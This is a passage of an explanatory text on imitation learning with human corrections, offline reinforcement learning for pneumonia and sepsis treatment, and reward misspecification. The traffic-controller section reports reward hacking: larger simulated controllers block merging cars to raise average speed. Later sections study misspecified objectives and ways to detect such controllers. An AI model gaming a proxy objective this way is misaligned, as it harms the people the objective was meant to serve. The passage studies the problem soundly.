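The theory leaves open how much corrections help in practice. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) measured this on eight robot tasks, such as hanging up a mug, packing books into storage and making microwave popcorn. They started from policies trained on demonstrations, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which the robot worked by itself until an operator took over to correct it. They collected the corrections in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round.

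The original policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average, rising to 58.3% with more demonstrations and 93.9% with corrections. In a simulated task that involved opening a fridge and picking up a radio, extra demonstrations seemed to make the robot worse (30.4%, down from 39.6%), while corrections raised its success rate to 90.0%. The real-world figures come from only 25 attempts per condition, but corrections produced the highest success rate on every task.

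Most of the gain came from having any corrections, and collecting them in rounds added less. In the two simulated tasks, a single batch of 100 corrected runs gave success rates of 89.2% and 80.0%, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% for four rounds. The choice of training data could matter much more. The best method used only the original demonstrations and the stretches where the operator was in control. When the researchers also trained on the robot's own movements during those runs, success in a strawberry-picking task fell to 10.8%, from 53.2% for the original policy, apparently because the robot had learned to copy its own mistakes.

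The same number of runs can require different amounts of human effort. Operators had to watch every run, but Ai and colleagues counted only the time operators spent in control, which fell by 72% per run between the first and last rounds. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which automates the return of control from the operator to the agent, compared the amount of recorded data instead. Across seven tasks, it raised the average success rate by 49.1 percentage points and used about 74% less additional recording time than full demonstrations.

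DAgger relies on an expert who always gives the right answer, but people make mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot and stepped in when they thought it was going wrong. The human's action led to a better expected outcome than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Mistakes are a problem for demonstrations too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, with a noisy expert, the difficulty of learning from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas feedback on situations the learner reaches itself avoids this.

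Several groups have applied the idea to driving. *TakeAD* (2025) uses moments when an expert takes over from the car to train the policy to prefer the expert's action to its own. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats human takeovers as imperfect examples and tests the trained policies in 596 simulated scenarios reconstructed from real takeovers.

In earlier driving versions of DAgger, the expert could take over too early or too late, or react to things the car could not see. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) addresses both problems by simulating the next few moments to decide when the expert should step in and what it should do. On the simulated benchmark Longest6 v2, its driving score was 45, compared with 22 for the existing system SimLingo. On Fail2Drive, which tests unfamiliar situations, it succeeded in 63% of cases, compared with 55%.

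The two benchmarks use different measures, so the gains are not directly comparable, but a smaller gain in unfamiliar situations is to be expected. A car makes small errors on every practice drive, so an expert has many chances to correct them. But a rare outside event, such as a wildfire beside the road, may never occur while anyone is there to show the car what to do.

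## Pneumonia and sepsis: models trained on hospital records

A hospital cannot let a model practise on patients, so developers of medical models rely heavily on records of what doctors did and what happened next. These records show the outcome of the treatment each patient received, but not what would have happened under a different one. They also omit much of what the doctors knew when they chose the treatment. A model can fit such records very well and still be dangerous when used to change treatment.

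### A rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the 1990s, an American project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died, and included 46 facts about each patient from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma.

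The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight models did well. Of the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

One of the methods produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that, on one of the project's datasets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, though any doctor would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The 46 facts did not include how intensively a hospital had treated a patient.

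The model's prediction for asthma patients was therefore an average over the care they usually got. Suppose that 90% of them go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Their overall risk is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%.

The predicted risk of 6% is correct for asthma patients who receive the usual care, and it is well below the average of 11%. But suppose 25% of them would die if they were sent home. A hospital that sends them home because of the low prediction takes away the treatment that kept their risk low.

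The data could not have revealed the 25% because the database contained only hospital patients, with no examples of asthma patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap and had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. To avoid this assumption, researchers would need to send patients home or to hospital at random, which Cooper and colleagues considered unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

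Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care. Penalizing missed deaths more heavily would not have solved it either. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule-learning program trained for this task with different penalties for different mistakes. Such penalties help when training counts a missed death as no worse than an unnecessary admission. But few asthma patients in the records died, so the asthma rule caused few missed deaths there, and a larger penalty would hardly have affected it.

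### Finding and editing the rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

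The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they could not see. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

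Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate terms, each of which a person can inspect as a graph:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(cancer) + … + terms for some pairs of facts

The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of variables. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. At least on these data, a hospital could have used a model its doctors could check without giving up accuracy.

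This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a doctor can delete or change the asthma term. For example, if a patient's other facts add up to −2.2 (a risk of about 10%) and the asthma term is −0.5, the total is −2.7, or a risk of 6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15%.

Deleting the asthma term may not be enough, because the model would then give asthma patients the same risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma. Redrawing the term requires a number that the data do not contain, so a doctor has to supply it. Either edit would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. A developer who judged the model by that score alone would undo the edit.

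Retraining the model without any information about asthma is different from deleting the asthma term from the trained model. Caruana and colleagues note that many facts about patients are correlated, so removing one and retraining can change the graphs for the others. Part of the asthma pattern could then reappear under wheezing, for example.

The new model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating both patterns before editing them. The 1990s team had found the asthma rule and worried about others like it, but had missed these two.

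Checking every term becomes impractical in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they took three patients and examined only the six terms that contributed most to each one's predicted risk. This check could easily miss a dangerous rule about a rare condition.

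### How the AI Clinician chose treatments

The pneumonia model predicted a risk, and doctors made the decision. Researchers tried something more ambitious for *sepsis*, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about doses.

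*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, the AI Clinician, that uses reinforcement learning to choose the doses. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. It learned entirely from hospital records, without treating anyone, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

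The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. They summarised each step with 48 measurements and other facts, then sorted similar summaries into 750 groups, called states. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, from none to high, which made 25 possible treatments. The researchers used counts from the records to estimate how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each treatment. Each record ended with a score of +100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

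The long-run value of giving treatment a in state s, known as its *Q-value*, is then

Q(s, a) = average over the possible next states of [reward on arrival + 0.99 × the highest Q-value available there].

The factor of 0.99 makes a later reward count slightly less. If 90% of patients survive after a given final treatment, its value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Working backwards from the end gives the values of earlier treatments.

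The AI Clinician recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value. The researchers found these values by starting with a random policy, calculating each treatment's value under it, switching to the treatments with higher values, and repeating this until the policy stopped changing. Q-learning, a better-known method, estimates the same values directly from the recorded steps, without first building a table of how patients move between states.

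In the test hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. It also recommended less fluid on average. Patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the recommended doses had the lowest death rate. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 points and the doctors' policy at 56.9.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

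Since no patient had received the AI Clinician's treatment, the estimate of 84.5 had to come from patients whom doctors had treated much as it would have done. The researchers gave each patient's outcome a weight, which they calculated by multiplying the following ratio over all the steps in the record:

(chance that the AI Clinician picks the recorded treatment) ÷ (chance that doctors pick it)

For this calculation, they assumed that the AI Clinician would give its recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. A single disagreement therefore makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have, so the score depends almost entirely on patients whose doctors agreed with the AI Clinician at nearly every step.

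Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that this method leaves out the hard cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it hardly affects the AI Clinician's score if the AI Clinician would have chosen a different treatment, whether or not that treatment would have helped. They also pointed to an odd result in the original paper. A policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues built.

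Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for giving no drugs came only from the healthiest patients, who had received none. They added that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it could not have benefited from the same bias. The higher doses show that it had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but the patients behind its own score may still have been atypical, and the no-drug result shows that this scoring method can rank a terrible policy above ordinary care.

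The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 also seems too high. A survivor with a full 72-hour record contributes about 84 points instead of 100 because of the factor of 0.99, and survivors with shorter records contribute somewhat more. A score of 84.5 would mean that almost everyone survived. But 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital, which fits the doctors' score of 56.9 well. Better doses might save some of these patients, but it is hard to believe they would save nearly all of them.

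Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the model recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and hand-picked a single patient. They noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, and suggested that something missing from the data probably explained this. If so, the model lacked the context it needed to interpret the case.

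The four-hour steps can also hide context. A patient's blood pressure may collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one step. The summary might then show a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a model could learn from this to give the drug to people who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse, but they defended rewarding only survival because earlier trials had found that treatments aimed at better short-term readings sometimes led to more deaths.

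### Why treatments for the sickest patients look harmful

Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the patients most likely to die. A model that cannot fully tell these patients apart from healthier ones will associate the treatment with death. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and Jeter and colleagues argued that it led the AI Clinician to avoid treating very sick patients.

Suppose that a single state contains 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and that a high dose helps both groups.

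| | Patients given a high dose | Survived | Patients given no drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 90 | 60% | 10 | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 10 | 95% | 90 | 90% |
| Whole state | 100 | 63.5% | 100 | 85% |

The high dose raises survival in each row but appears to lower it across the whole state, because most patients who received it were severely ill. A model given only the state will recommend withholding the drug. Training it on ten times as many patients would increase its confidence in this wrong recommendation.

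Missing information also produced the asthma rule, but with the opposite effect. The pneumonia data left out the intensive treatment that patients with asthma received, so a dangerous condition looked protective. In the sepsis data, a helpful treatment looks dangerous because the records only partly capture how sick the patients were.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found such a bias against aggressive treatment when they trained a similar system on 21,189 intensive care stays. The system's states mixed patients in *septic shock*, a severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure, with patients who were not in shock. Within a state, doctors gave the two groups very different doses of vasopressor, evidently because they were using information that the states did not capture.

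To reduce the bias, the researchers gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, clinical condition and outcome before sorting patients into states. Patients in shock then shared states with other patients less often, and when they did, doctors had given the two groups more similar doses.

This made the comparison fairer, but it could not correct for anything that was never measured. The revised system still recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them. Some bias may have remained, or doctors may sometimes give too much, and the records are not enough to tell which. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so the bias does not dominate every such system.

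Liu and colleagues also replaced the single recommendation with a range. For each patient, their system showed which doses it accepted, which it rejected and which had no precedent in the data. This warns doctors about edge conditions, which a single recommendation would not do. The system rejected 69.9% of the doctors' recorded choices with 99% confidence. That confidence level accounts for chance variation between patients but not for confounding, which can make even a very precise comparison wrong.

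### Lucky results among rare treatments

*How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises the concern that the AI Clinician's method gives consistently low values to the usual treatments for severely ill patients, while rarer treatments may get high values that are mostly noise.

Suppose that 40% of the patients in some state survive whatever the doctors do. One treatment is standard, and about 1,000 patients have received it. The other 24 are rare, with five patients each. The standard treatment will show a survival rate close to 40%, for a value of about −20. For any one rare treatment, the chance that at least four of the five patients survive is

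5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.087.

The chance that this happens for at least one of the 24 is

1 − (1 − 0.087)²⁴ = 0.89.

So in 89% of such states, at least one rare treatment will appear to save 80% or more of patients and have a value of at least +60. The agent picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, so the one it considers optimal will almost always be one that did well by chance. A neural network's outputs often drift towards an average on unfamiliar inputs, but Q-values in a table don't, because an entry based on five patients depends only on what happened to those five.

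The error then spreads to earlier treatments, because the value of each one includes the highest Q-value in the states it leads to. Treatments that tend to bring patients into this state will therefore look better than they are.

Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times and let the AI Clinician choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often. In their reply, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

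This restriction rules out many flukes, but 5% of a state is only about 13 steps. The training data contained 13,666 admissions averaging about 14 steps each, or roughly 260 steps per state. With 13 patients and a true survival rate of 40%, the chance of seeing 80% or more survive is only about 0.1%, compared with 8.7% for five patients, but smaller flukes remain likely. In the other 237 states, the recommended treatment was at or below the 5% mark.

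Park and colleagues tested whether the records contain enough information to compare treatments. They trained 81 models to predict how a patient's condition would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Models that received the doses doctors gave during that time were about as accurate as models that did not. If doses barely help to predict what happens next, many of the differences between Q-values may come from chance or from facts missing from the records. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might have made more use of the doses.

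### Pessimism and its price

One remedy for lucky results is *pessimism*, which marks down treatments with little evidence behind them. A simple version subtracts a penalty from each Q-value:

cautious value = Q(s, a) − k/√n

Here n is the number of times doctors gave treatment a in state s, and k sets how cautious the agent is. The square root is there because the typical error of an average is proportional to 1/√n.

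With k = 300 in the example above, the standard treatment's value falls from −20 to about −29. The value of a rare treatment that four of five patients survived falls from +60 to −74. Even if all five survived, it falls from +100 to −34, so the agent chooses the standard treatment. With k = 200, the agent would still wrongly choose a rare treatment that all five patients survived, and at least one of the 24 would have such a record in about 22% of states.

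The drawback is that the agent also rejects rare treatments that are better. Suppose one of them saves 60% of patients instead of 40%, and its record shows this. With k = 300, the agent will not recommend it until at least 37 patients have received it. If doctors follow the agent's advice in the meantime, they will stop giving the treatment, and it may never reach 37 patients.

Pessimism does not correct for confounding. In the table above, the high dose looked bad because of which patients received it. A thousand more cases would shrink its small-sample penalty, but it would still look bad for the same reason. An agent that is pessimistic about small samples can therefore still withhold a common and effective treatment from the sickest patients.

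Other methods keep the agent close to what doctors usually do. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, point out that this limits the agent to practice that may be poor. They trained networks to find treatments to avoid, rather than the best one to give, by estimating how likely each treatment is to lead to a "dead-end", a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If that chance is 80%, a policy should choose the treatment no more than 20% of the time.

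This method needs less evidence, because it only has to show that a treatment often ends badly, not that it beats every alternative. Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. But the estimate comes from the same kind of record, so if doctors use a treatment only when a patient is already close to death, the method could mistake the treatment for the cause of death.

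### Treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used two models to balance imitation against estimated value. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A second model then picks the one with the best estimated outcome, favoring candidates on which its two internal estimates agree.

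The number of proposals controls how far the system can depart from normal practice. If the imitating model gives a treatment a 1% chance, a set of eight proposals will include it only about 8% of the time, so the second model can seldom choose it. With a single proposal, the system just imitates doctors. Pei and colleagues caution that even when the system stays close to the imitating model, the records may not contain enough similar cases for every treatment it chooses.

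On held-out patients from the Boston database that Komorowski and colleagues had used, the new policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). A second estimation method gave a consistent result. Both methods still infer from old records what would have happened under treatments that doctors did not give. The language model learns what doctors usually do rather than a correct answer, so its role is quite unlike answering medical exam questions.

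Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may later add another, vasopressin. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), used reinforcement learning for a narrower question, when to add vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and validated it on the rest, according to a 2025 summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*.

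According to Lesnick's review for the medical site JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It would have started the drug after a median of four hours of shock instead of five, and when the norepinephrine dose was 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to a death rate of about 35%.

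This policy recommends more aggressive treatment than the doctors gave, so it does not show the bias that Liu and colleagues found. Choosing when to add one drug is also simpler than choosing among 25 combinations every four hours, and the validation covered far more hospitals than the Boston data. But the main comparison, like the one in the AI Clinician study, is between patients whose doctors happened to agree with the model and patients whose doctors did not, and the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

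*ABC'S of AI*, a guide that uses OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies, describes the *E-value*, a measure of this weakness. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value of about 1.46 when deaths are common, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it made both the treatment and the outcome about 1.46 times as likely. A doctor's impression of how fast a patient was getting worse could plausibly have an effect of that size.

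Lesnick found the study interesting but did not think it should change practice yet. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study did not show that reinforcement learning was better than clinicians at these decisions. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), discussed a different observational study from 2025 and argued that the severity of the shock affects outcomes more than any particular time limit for starting vasopressin.

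Earlier randomised trials only partly support the model's advice. The review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, found no overall reduction in deaths with vasopressin. Among the less severely ill patients in VASST, however, 35.8% of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those given only norepinephrine. This fits the idea that vasopressin helps more when doctors start it before shock becomes severe, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup of a trial that found no overall benefit.

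The OVISS team planned to introduce the model in clinical settings before expanding nationally, HospiMedica reported in *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A separate randomised trial, VASSPR, tests more directly when to start vasopressin. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The threshold each hospital uses is random, so neither group should have systematically sicker patients. The trial can show whether starting early saves lives, but because both thresholds are fixed, it cannot show whether the model's choices for individual patients are better than a simple rule.

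## A traffic controller rewarded for average speed

The AI Clinician had a reasonable objective, patient survival, but could learn only from old records. In a simulator, an agent can try any action and see what follows, so a failure there can come from the objective alone. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated traffic controller rewarded for average speed instead of short journeys. The more capable versions learned to stop cars from joining the motorway.

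### The merging experiment

In the simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a motorway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network sets the acceleration of each of the other cars, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

The researchers wanted short journey times and little acceleration. Their proxy objective replaced journey time with average speed, which looks harmless because faster traffic usually shortens journey times.

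Among networks trained at different sizes, the smaller ones merged their cars and slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while the larger ones stopped their cars before they could merge. Stopping the cars raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic. It also raised the average journey time, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

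An invented example shows the arithmetic. Nine cars travel at 30 metres per second while the controller holds a tenth at 0, so the average speed is

(9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27.

If the tenth car merges and all ten slow to 25, the average is 25. The controller therefore scores higher by never letting the car in, so the tenth driver never arrives. The other nine each save 20 seconds over three kilometres, or three minutes in total.

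Speed cannot fall below zero, so one stuck car lowers the average by at most 3 metres per second however long it waits, while its journey time can grow without limit. The number of cars also matters, because with four cars on the motorway instead of nine, blocking would give an average of 24 metres per second and merging would score higher.

The controller received the speeds of its own cars, so its input included the relevant context, but its reward gave a stopped car too little weight. Blocking earned more reward each time, so the controller got no corrective feedback. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned a wrong goal from a correct reward, this controller learned the behavior that was rewarded.

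When Pan and colleagues let a traffic controller choose its acceleration in finer steps, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell.

### An abrupt change with size

The switch from merging to blocking was sudden. Past a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. They tested nine proxies across traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game, varying the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped with five of the proxies, and with four of those five, behaviour also changed abruptly.

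Other proxies worked well. In the video game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points in the ordinary game, which was the true objective.

It is not obvious why a small network would miss a strategy as simple as stopping. But if the change is abrupt, a developer who extrapolates from tests of small controllers will get no warning.

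Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad controllers without measuring the true reward. They compared each controller's actions with those of a small controller that people had checked and found acceptable. Seven of the 23 controllers for the average-speed proxy were bad. Two detectors, which averaged the differences in behaviour over time, ranked a bad controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A third detector, which used the range of the differences, did so 71% of the time. Its best result was 88%, on the pandemic task, but it reached only 57% on another version of the merging task. A developer therefore could not rely on any one of the detectors.

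### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's objective rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The objective never changes, and the agent eventually maximizes it.

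The agent will push the true value below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough. The theorem holds whatever route the agent takes.

Suppose that two attributes share a fixed budget, a + b = 1, and that the true value is ln a + ln b, so a shortage of either one is very bad. The example matches the theorem exactly if the attributes are taken to be ln a and ln b, since these can fall without limit. The best split is half each, which is worth 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.39. Now suppose an agent starts from a = 0.2 and maximises a alone.

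| a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | −13.82 |

The agent helps at first because people had too little of a. By a = 0.8 it has undone that gain, and the value then falls towards minus infinity. Anyone who stopped checking at a = 0.5 would have thought the objective was good.

Both conditions matter. If some rule kept b from falling below 0.3, the agent would finish at −1.56, still better than where it started. If the true value were a + b, it would always equal 1, so the agent could do no harm.

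Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes. Alternatively, people could keep updating the objective to reward whatever they currently value most at the margin. In the example, they would reward *a* until it reached 0.5 and then stop. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective.

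Average speed does not quite fit the model, because it does count a stopped car, with a speed of zero. Neth (2026) raised the general objection that a proxy can depend on everything people value and still be too simple. In response, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which such proxies can also be catastrophic.

They illustrate a related result with a railway junction where an agent sets two switches for two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. If an agent's objective matched those values for the first three settings but valued the crash at 1.0, a powerful optimiser would choose the crash. Whenever people consider no outcome perfect, there is a proxy objective that misjudges only the worst outcome and leads a powerful optimiser to choose it. With 20 switches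 there are about a million settings, so an objective could be right about all but one of them and still lead to the worst.

This result shows only that such an objective exists, and training may be very unlikely to produce it. Cross and colleagues take the result as a reason to limit how hard agents optimise. A *quantiliser*, for example, picks at random from the top share of options instead of always taking the best. If it picked from the top 1% of a million settings, it would choose the one misjudged setting about once in 10,000 choices. That protection shrinks as the number of overrated settings grows.

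Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result. Even if a designer can convey very little about what people want, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better on average than a policy with no information. In the table, any stopping point between a = 0.2 and a = 0.8 gives a better result than the start. But a designer cannot use the theorem to work out where to stop, and limiting an agent's optimisation also limits the good it can do.

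### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent might also guard against a bad objective by treating it as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to favour dirt paths over grass. She never considers lava, so her reward does not penalise it. When the robot later encounters lava on the way to the target, it drives straight into it.

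In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the settings she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true rewards from the one she stated. Since there was no lava in training, a reward that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour there as the one Alice wrote. The robot therefore can't infer anything about lava from the fact that her reward doesn't mention it.

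Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. In another invented example, the robot loses 1 point for each step. The direct path takes four steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes eight. The robot considers three equally likely values for a lava square.

| Path | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 | −24 |
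| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava, just as it would if it took the stated reward literally. To avoid the lava, it has to choose the path with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this cautious planning method.

The experiment used maps of dirt and grass for training and maps with 5% lava for testing. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. It did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target before the robot began to reason about it.

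The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the unfamiliar squares in the table had been worth +10 each, the robot would still have taken the detour and given up 24 points.

When the robot is very unsure, its behavior also depends on the choice of reference point that worst-case planning compares rewards with. If that point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put, which is sensible next to lava but could be dangerous in moving traffic.

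The same reasoning could help with the motorway. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training and then conflicting readings for some of the squares, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. Speed and journey time similarly improve together in ordinary traffic. A controller that considered both as possible objectives would avoid a plan that did terribly on either, but its designer would have to include journey time among the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method cannot be expected to work unless the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. They tested it only in small grid worlds, with rewards that were weighted sums of features.

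A robot could be less cautious if it asked questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns a task from demonstrations. It checks how much each feature of the task varies across them to work out which features the person was controlling and which they left unclear. It then tells the person what it is unsure about, such as how to handle the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It can ask only about features it already represents.

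### Staying close to human driving

Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely. The controller created an out-of-distribution situation by blocking the ramp, and speed no longer indicated short journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. Given a *base policy*, such as human-like driving, a reward is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Outside them, the two rewards can differ by any amount. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

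In the merging task, they found that average speed was positively correlated with the true reward under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues had reported a negative correlation for the same substitution, but they measured it on controllers they were training to maximise speed. The findings are compatible because high speeds go with short journeys when people drive normally in varying traffic, but with long journeys when a controller can raise the average speed by blocking cars.

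Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well a new policy does compared with the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. D measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. The result applies only if the base policy sometimes does everything the new policy does. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D = 1.2, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2)/0.8 = 0.35. If D = 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than human driving despite its higher proxy reward.

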